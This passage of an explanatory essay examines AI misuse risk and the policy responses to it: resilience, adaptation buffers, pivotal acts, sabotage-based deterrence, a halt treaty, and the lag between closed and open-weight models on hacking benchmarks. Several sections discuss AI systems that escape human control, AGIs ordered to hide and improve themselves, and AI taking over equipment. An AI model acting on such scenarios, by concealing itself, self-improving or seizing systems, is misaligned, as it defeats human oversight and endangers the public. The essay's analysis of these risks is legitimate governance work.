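The effects of measures at different links multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year plan attacks that would each cause $1 billion of damage. If avoidance deters half of them, defence stops 80% of the remaining attempts, and remedy halves the damage from the two that succeed, yearly damage falls from $20 billion to $1 billion. But if wider access to AI raises the number of groups to 200, the same measures leave $10 billion of damage a year. If each attack could start a pandemic, even two successes a year would be intolerable,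 however well the other measures worked.

### Who has a reason to pay

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that organisations underinvest in resilience partly because they bear the cost of measures that benefit everyone. A company that screens DNA orders, for example, pays for the screening and may lose customers to a company that doesn't screen. The problem is smaller for a measure like a hospital's generator, which mainly protects the hospital's own patients. Governments can improve the incentives with tax credits, or by promising in advance to buy a vaccine if someone develops it.

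Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wants society to speed up technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. One of his proposals in *d/acc* (2025) is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A grid operator would then have a financial reason to secure its controllers before an attack, though the threat of liability would matter less to a small utility that could not pay for the damage from a regional blackout anyway.

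Funding for this preparation has been modest so far. The UK's AISI has awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems, while OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for computing infrastructure over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that is for several causes, including technical work on resilience.

### The adaptation buffer

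Toner calls the time available for this work the *adaptation buffer*. It is the period between the first appearance of an ability in a leading model and its wide availability, when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Adaptation succeeds only if

buffer > time to build the defence + time to roll it out.

If the buffer is nine months, a software patch that takes two weeks to write and four months to install will be ready in time, but a vaccine factory that takes three years to build will be 27 months late.

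Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of an ability, or researchers can forecast it earlier, so that work on defences starts before any model has it. In the example, a six-month delay and a year's warning would still leave the factory nine months late. Slow measures therefore have to begin before anyone knows the exact threat, which favours measures that work against many threats. Toner's examples include a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpiles of protective equipment. In early 2025 she thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with them.

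Patching can also take longer than the published average suggests. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that serious bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, whoever reports a bug then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. That adds up to about two months, but the average can include only bugs that have been patched. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by November 2, the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and well over half had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some of the unpatched reports may be false alarms.

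The exact pace of patching is uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that about five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Either figure was a small share of what the models had found. Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code went much faster, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

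A patch protects nobody until users install it. A grid operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown before updating its controllers, and attackers can look for operators that have not yet updated. Each patch also fixes only one flaw, and the next model may find others. Bernardi and colleagues therefore define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying new risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they work. They warn that knowing about a danger is not enough, since society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

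### How much restriction supporters would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They consider it brittle because it protects society only as long as the restriction holds. One leak of a model's weights, or one cheaper training method, could give attackers powerful AI before schools and hospitals had prepared.

*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three features that make an intervention harder to justify: it acts on harm that has not happened yet, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June directive against Fable 5 had all three. The paper also describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a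 programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

But they write that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that good testing before release could give defenders more time. Toner goes further and wants some restriction to lengthen the buffer. She values the current practice, in which companies keep the most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for the same reason. Özcan and colleagues, who would limit access to the riskiest open-weight models, say that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI.

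Buterin distrusts central control, which he thinks is often dangerous itself, but he would accept a drastic measure if liability proved too weak. It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week, and the bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Buterin is thinking mainly of superintelligent AI that escapes human control, but the aim is again to gain time to prepare. He calls the measure a stopgap because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

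These differences matter for a model like Heron, the invented example from the previous section. Toner would support holding back its weights for three months while maintainers fix software, and Narayanan and Kapoor might not object. None of the three would support a permanent law against publishing such models.

Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, preparation can also make a model safer to publish, as the software fixes did for Heron. But published weights become available in every country at once, and a country with well-defended hospitals and power companies might be ready for a model that would do great damage in a poorer neighbour.

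### Attacks that may have no affordable defence

Some attacks may be so much cheaper to carry out than to defend against that no realistic buffer is long enough. Anthropic raised this worry about biological weapons in its reply to the July open letter, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that attackers may keep the advantage even if public institutions have far more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Research meant for defence can also help attackers.

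Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a bioweapon takes more than information. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and the skill to handle both. Controls on materials and equipment work whether the attacker learned the method from a model, a website or a textbook. This is a good reason to start with screening, but the need for skill is less reassuring. According to the Singapore Consensus, AI systems now outperform experts with doctorates on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse. These results do not show that a novice could do the laboratory work, but they are a reason to rely less on attackers' ignorance.

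Another reply is that some defences are cheap and don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which most buildings filter their air and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus. About 60% of them wear masks when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months. The arithmetic is sound, because an outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect 3 others, and filters and masks each halve transmission, the average falls to 0.75. But with a virus as contagious as measles, where each infected person would otherwise infect at least 12 others, the same measures leave the average at 3 or more and the outbreak keeps growing. Most buildings also lack such filters today, and fitting them would take years.

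Supporters can also argue that restriction doesn't solve the problem. If an ability will eventually become easy to obtain, a country that relied on restriction alone will be less prepared when it does. This is a strong argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that wide access is safe in the meantime. If a vaccine takes two years to reach people, delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by even a few months could save many lives.

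Toner admits that her strategy might fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, during an economic or geopolitical crisis. It might also fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, because there would then be no buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at the ordinary lawmaking, funding and coordination that resilience requires. There is also little evidence so far on how well resilience measures work against AI-enabled attacks. If an attack has no affordable defence, or the defence can't be ready in time, the remaining protection is to stop anyone from spreading the ability to carry it out, including developers in countries that have not agreed to any limits.

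## The case for stopping dangerous projects elsewhere

Even if a developer guards its weights, screens its customers and helps hospitals prepare, a company in another country can train an equally powerful model and give it to anyone. Supporters of a fifth answer conclude that careful governments and developers must also find and stop dangerous projects elsewhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

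Most people who hold this view worry mainly about AI systems with dangerous aims of their own. But stopping a project also keeps its model away from human attackers, and Scher and colleagues point out that people who don't worry about misalignment might support a halt for that reason.

### If obedient systems spread

One argument for stopping other projects assumes that alignment works. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reasons roughly as follows:

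1. The first AGIs will obey whoever controls them, because such systems are probably easier to build than ones with good values of their own, and because the people in charge like power.
2. If AI improves gradually, the first group with an AGI can't safely stop everyone else from building one. It would have to hack rival projects and then watch for new ones, which might fail or start a nuclear war.
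3. More and more people therefore get AGIs, which become able to improve themselves.
4. Anyone who controls one can tell it to hide, make itself smarter and develop new weapons. Whoever does this first probably wins.
5. Eventually somebody gives that order, and the result is extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do. That payoff fits only people who would rather rule the world than live in peace, but someone who prefers peace may also strike first out of fear. In an invented example, an actor values peace at 10, winning by surprise attack at 8 and being attacked at 0, and thinks each of the others has a 2% chance of attacking. With five others, the chance that none attacks is 0.98^5, or about 90%, so waiting is worth about 9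 and the actor waits. With twenty others, the chance falls to about 67%, so waiting is worth only about 6.7 and the actor strikes.

A commenter on the essay objected that the second and fourth steps conflict. If the first attack succeeds, the leading group could have stopped its rivals after all. If stopping rivals is too hard, the attacker can't stop new ones from appearing either. Herd replied that such an attack might be possible but very bloody, so decent people would put it off and a ruthless person would not. After the discussion, Herd concluded that the first groups to control AGIs would probably try to stop the others, even at great risk. That conclusion repairs the argument but changes the prediction, because AGIs might never spread widely.

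The fourth step also holds only if attackers can prepare in secret and defenders can't keep up. A secret project needs chips, electricity and materials, which other governments might notice. Herd replies that an AGI could build underground or far from Earth, though this would presumably take longer and give others more time to catch up or find the project.

The argument is weaker when only a few actors have such systems. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war. Herd thinks a handful of AGIs under government control could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. The essay ends with the hope that the first people to have a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and get other governments to accept it by sharing the benefits.

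### A careful leader and an international agency

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a less violent way for a careful developer to use its lead. He imagines a company called Magma that expects to build AI powerful enough to transform the world within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. He also imagines an organisation called IAIA, which tracks such projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed agency. Karnofsky assumes both are competent and well-meaning.

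In phase 1, Magma does not yet have a reliably aligned system that powerful. It works on alignment, protects its weights from theft and looks for deals with other companies that would reduce the pressure to race. It also gathers evidence on whether misaligned AI is a real danger. IAIA monitors companies and checks their security. Both share information selectively. They might publish evidence of the danger, but give only developers they consider cautious access to a technique that would also make models more powerful.

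Phase 2 begins when Magma has a powerful, aligned system but less careful developers may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma then practises *defensive deployment*, spreading its safe system quickly to make the world harder to attack. The system could, for example, find and repair security holes or help IAIA track dangerous projects. Magma also keeps improving its models to stay ahead, and offers other developers cheaper ways to align theirs. If none of this is enough, IAIA asks governments to clamp down on AI development, and to threaten or use force if necessary.

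In phase 3, there is little risk of anyone deploying a misaligned system. The main dangers then include people who misuse AI that does exactly what they want, like the grid attacker. Karnofsky discusses how to prevent misuse only briefly, and wrote in 2022 that researchers had explored it relatively little. But misuse also happens before phase 3, as the August warning about industrial controllers showed.

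Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a small example of defensive deployment. Patching there has been slow, which shows how much the plan depends on a long lead. No organisation has IAIA's role. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI can test foreign models they have access to, but they can't shut down the projects that made them.

Magma and IAIA must also decide which developers count as cautious, and a company has an obvious motive to see its rivals as reckless. Karnofsky recognises a similar bias in the most extreme case, where Magma considers deploying a risky system because others are about to deploy worse ones, and he wants a high bar for that decision.

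### One decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, doubt that gradual measures would work in time. They expect other AGIs to follow soon after the first, and think that one of them would destroy the world unless somebody prevented it. Someone would therefore have to use an early AGI for a *pivotal act*, a single action that ends the period of danger. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* warns against stretching the term, which it says was originally defined as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later.

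Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He has said he doesn't recommend this and uses it to show how powerful the act would have to be. He argues that nobody has found an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other AGI, because none exists.

Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepts that a badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build one if other projects continue. But he denies that the first developer should therefore prepare to destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities well before it has AGI, and can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

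Critch's main objection is that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. When employees leave and tell others about the plan, rival companies fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. The company must also hire people willing to invade other people's property, and may find it hard to trust them. A team that gets a powerful system will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Critch does want humanity to have emergency means of disabling hardware, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he does not want AGI developers planning to build them.

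Commenters replied that supporters of pivotal acts are simply more pessimistic about persuading governments. Telling a worried developer that stopping dangerous projects is a job for the United Nations does not help if the developer can't get the United Nations to do it.

In response, Critch suggested in a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), that many states and companies could each carry out part of the change. His example was a more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that automatically disable computers that seem to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote. Another commenter wondered what would happen after a false alarm, or if the suspected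 computers were in China or Russia.

These are serious problems with the emitter network, but they don't rebut Critch's main objection, which is that a company's secret plan to attack its rivals makes the race worse as soon as the rivals learn of it, whether or not a better plan exists.

Soares addresses legitimacy in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but does not expect one, so he thinks the job of ending the immediate danger will fall to whoever is in a position to do it. He argues that this group should then pass the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. It should not make its own values permanent, just as we would not want the Romans to have made theirs permanent 2,000 years ago.

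This is a reasonable rule for the group, but nobody else could enforce it. Soares expects people wise enough to solve alignment to also be willing to give up control. His evidence is that the serious alignment researchers he knows are trying to avoid deciding the future for everyone. But those researchers may not be in charge when the time comes. Herd fears that the most ruthless actor would move first.

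### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments have a better claim than a company to act against foreign projects, but they can also start wars. *The rival AI deployment problem* considers what a state can do when a rival is close to deploying advanced AI. The state can try to delay the programme by threatening sanctions or cyberattacks. This needs nobody's consent but risks a conflict that neither side intended. Alternatively, the two states can negotiate beforehand about how they will use such AI. The essay calls an agreement the least bad option, although each side would need convincing evidence that the other was keeping to it.

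In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could deter great powers from trying to build AI that would let them dominate the others. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one power seemed close to building such AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. To reduce the danger of war, states would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

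The threat of sabotage would do little to stop a terrorist group, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose nonproliferation measures like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several objections to deterrence. Deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in the threat, and in a crisis there may always be someone who is unaware of it. Better chips and training methods would probably make deterrence temporary. A long stand-off could also make AI itself more dangerous, because each state would want systems that strongly favour its own side and keep rivals in check. The paper accepts that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of war, so these objections do not show that deterrence is worse than having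 no limits.

States would also have to act on uncertain intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 large data centres are running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies correctly flag 90% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They would flag 45 centres that are running such a project and 95 that are not, so if states attacked every flagged centre, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit the wrong target. Inspections could reduce these mistakes, but a state that allows them has already accepted part of a treaty.

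### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted such a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The halt could last decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. People could keep using existing AI.

The draft prohibits any new training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that became famous in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train it again under the treaty.

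A limit on operations also weakens as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The treaty therefore restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

Inspectors could verify the limit on training by locating AI chips and monitoring how their owners use them. Research is harder to check because people can keep ideas in their heads. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the field, so inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of people and computers. But the paper also expects AI to automate much of the research.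 That would make interviews less useful, because many copies of a model could do the work on a hidden server. The paper does not settle which research a treaty should prohibit.

Because the two leading countries don't trust each other, the draft treaty supports independent checks by both. Countries that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refuse could face sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project that was heading towards superintelligence. The treaty therefore also depends on sabotage, although inspections and economic pressure would normally come first.

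Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that the treaty would give up useful technology and America's lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think the present course could lead to human extinction. Someone who worries only about misuse has less reason to accept them, especially as the treaty would not remove the models that attackers can already download. The grid attacker could keep using Kimi K3, though nobody could legally train a stronger successor.

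### When extensive monitoring might be justified

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but humanity cannot put a ball back, and one day it may draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

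In such a world, even very rare malice would be disastrous. If one in ten million adults wanted to destroy a city and could, there would be 600 such people among six billion adults, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss six. Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing could protect that world, and imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records sound and video. Where the danger comes from powerful states with a reason to strike first, as in Herd's scenario, the remedy is stronger global governance.

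Bostrom argues only that this system might be justified if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation. He does not recommend building it now, and he recognises that a government could use it to entrench a tyranny. AI would justify such a system only if it gave people a catastrophic ability that was cheap, widely available and impossible to defend against. As long as dangerous models need large data centres, governments can watch those instead of everybody's home.

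| Proposal | Who enforces it | What it would stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each great power, against the others | A rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI | Models too weak to provoke an attack |
| Treaty to halt development | A coalition led by the United States and China | Larger training runs and some research | Models that people already have |
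| Extensive monitoring | Every state or a global authority | Individuals preparing an attack | A means of political repression |

### Diplomacy and prohibition in late 2026

Governments have agreed to much less than any of this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that AI should be "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree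 on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

An incident channel may still be a useful start. In a comment on Soares's essay, a supporter of international agreements compared AI diplomacy to nuclear diplomacy, which produced a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and the first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed it four years later. The commenter concluded that states can negotiate this kind of agreement in less than five years. Another commenter had warned that the world might have only one to five years between AI that matches the best scientists and AI that far surpasses them.

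Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks would matter most for stopping dangerous projects, but the compact is so far only a proposal.

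In September, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Congress has not passed the bill, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. If Scher and colleagues are right about China, either ban would cause a delay of only about six months unless other countries joined.

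### Who would control the enforcers

Whoever can stop every other AI project could end up with the only powerful AI, and a pivotal act would probably have this result. A developer able to disable its rivals' computers could also disable a government's computers if that government tried to restrain it.

A treaty reduces this danger by also binding the countries that enforce it. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could not train larger models either, and each would inspect the other. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty could help authoritarian governments in some ways, but they think the risk is lower than on the present course.

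The draft gives other countries much less protection. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and could add others later. Keeping the council small would let it respond quickly when AI changes, but a country such as Brazil could then have inspectors in its data centres without having a vote on the rules they enforce.

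## How long an ability stays with its first developer

Restricting a model, whether through a company's own service, a licence or a treaty, mainly delays the spread of its abilities. The value of the delay depends on the *capability lag*, the time between the first model with a given ability and the first freely available model with that ability. This lag sets the length of Toner's adaptation buffer. If the lag is only three weeks, a restriction inconveniences honest customers and achieves little else.

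People who disagree about restricting powerful models often disagree about how long other developers will take to match them. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

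### Measurements of the lag

To measure the lag, researchers usually give an open-weight model a set of tests, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for cyberattacks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically minded novice could do to those that normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

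AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyberattacks, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It puts less weight on the longer figure because it had only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall in one of them because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeated the comparison on new networks with stronger security. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the lag was about five months. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference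 too small to show which model is better. Neither model could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that those two closed OpenAI models succeeded on it in every completed run.

If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, Moonshot took about a month less than the shortest time Anthropic forecast in June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

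The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. In May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. The lag is longer on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between the closed models GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

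*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index and measured each model's lag on the day its weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, K3.1 Pro was 64, and Ergo, which Amazon released in December, was 175.

| Measurement | Abilities | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months behind Mythos 5 |
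| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months when the weights came out |

These figures differ partly because they measure the lag between different dates. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, so an average over several months will be longer than a figure for release day. All the estimates count from the closed model's release, but its developer may have had the ability internally for some time before that.

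The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in general ability, but it was 5 months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

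It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new method and narrowing as others work out what it did and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But three eras give only two comparisons, and AISI thought in December that the cyber gap had "broadly held" since July.

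### Why a dangerous ability can lag further behind

A general index averages many skills, most of them harmless. When Kimi K3 came out, it ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one such index, but it was much weaker at the kind of hacking that could threaten a power grid. According to UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of 32 on average in a hacking test called The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged step 28.5.

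The same assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, ideally one that lets the attacker run any command on the victim's computer. The best closed models produced attacks that could run any command for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 produced none.

The lag for Kimi K3 therefore depends on which ability counts as dangerous. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it once in July, so the lag on that measure was under four months. If the dangerous ability is taking full control of a computer through its browser, Kimi K3 had not yet caught up.

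A low success rate also offers less protection than it seems to. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can try many small companies needs to break into only one. But early failures against a single well-defended target might set off alarms, and AISI's networks had no active defenders to notice them.

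Tests can also understate an open model's abilities. AISI did not tune models for hacking before testing them, as a determined attacker might, and thinks its results are slightly too low for that reason. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If someone can restore that ability with a little fine-tuning, the model is closer to the leading closed models than its scores suggest.

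None of these results measures the lag for biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and the difference between Kimi K3's general and cyber scores supports that warning.

### Who can run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has been available for anyone to download since late July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. The model is a *mixture of experts*, a network divided into many smaller parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. This design saves a lot of computation but no storage, because the computer has to keep every part ready for use.

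The storage a model needs is its number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing the weights to 8 bits each reduces that to 2.8 terabytes, and compressing them to 4 bits reduces it to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A high-end gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so even the 4-bit version would need more than 40 cards.

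Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit version fills 18 H100s, which usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need three servers. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so a single eight-chip server can hold the 4-bit version with memory left for the text the model is processing. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, 24 H100s would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day.

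A state, a large company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can therefore run Kimi K3 privately. Most individuals can't buy the hardware, although some could rent it for a few days. A user could also keep the compressed weights in a workstation's ordinary memory, but the model would run slowly. AISI lets a model read and write up to 100 million tokens in one simulated attack, which would take almost 12 days at 100 tokens a second.

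For everyone else, the easiest way to use an open-weight model is through a company that hosts it, which costs very little. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Martin, each successful attack on the new networks with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. A hosting company can choose to check its customers and filter their requests, so publishing a model this large leaves some control with the owners of big computers. That control weakens as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

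### Rebuilding an ability as costs fall

Rebuilding an ability gets cheaper partly because better training methods need less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 arithmetic operations today would need a sixth of that in one year and a thirty-sixth, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two.

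Computing also gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $210 million. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, the total cost falls by a factor of 6 × 1.4, or 8.4, every year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
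| 0 | 10^26 | $210 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $25 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $350,000 |

The prices are assumptions, and the table leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only threefold a year, the run would still need 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, four times as many as in the table. A developer can also use a better method only after learning about it, which may take a while if the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

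Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that this progress also benefits the leaders. They distinguish an *access effect*, where more actors can reach a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, where each actor can reach a higher level with the same resources. Suppose that one company can afford 10^26 operations and another 10^25. After a year of sixfold progress, the smaller company can do what would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations a year earlier, which is still less than the larger company could do then. The larger company has also advanced sixfold and may have found new abilities.

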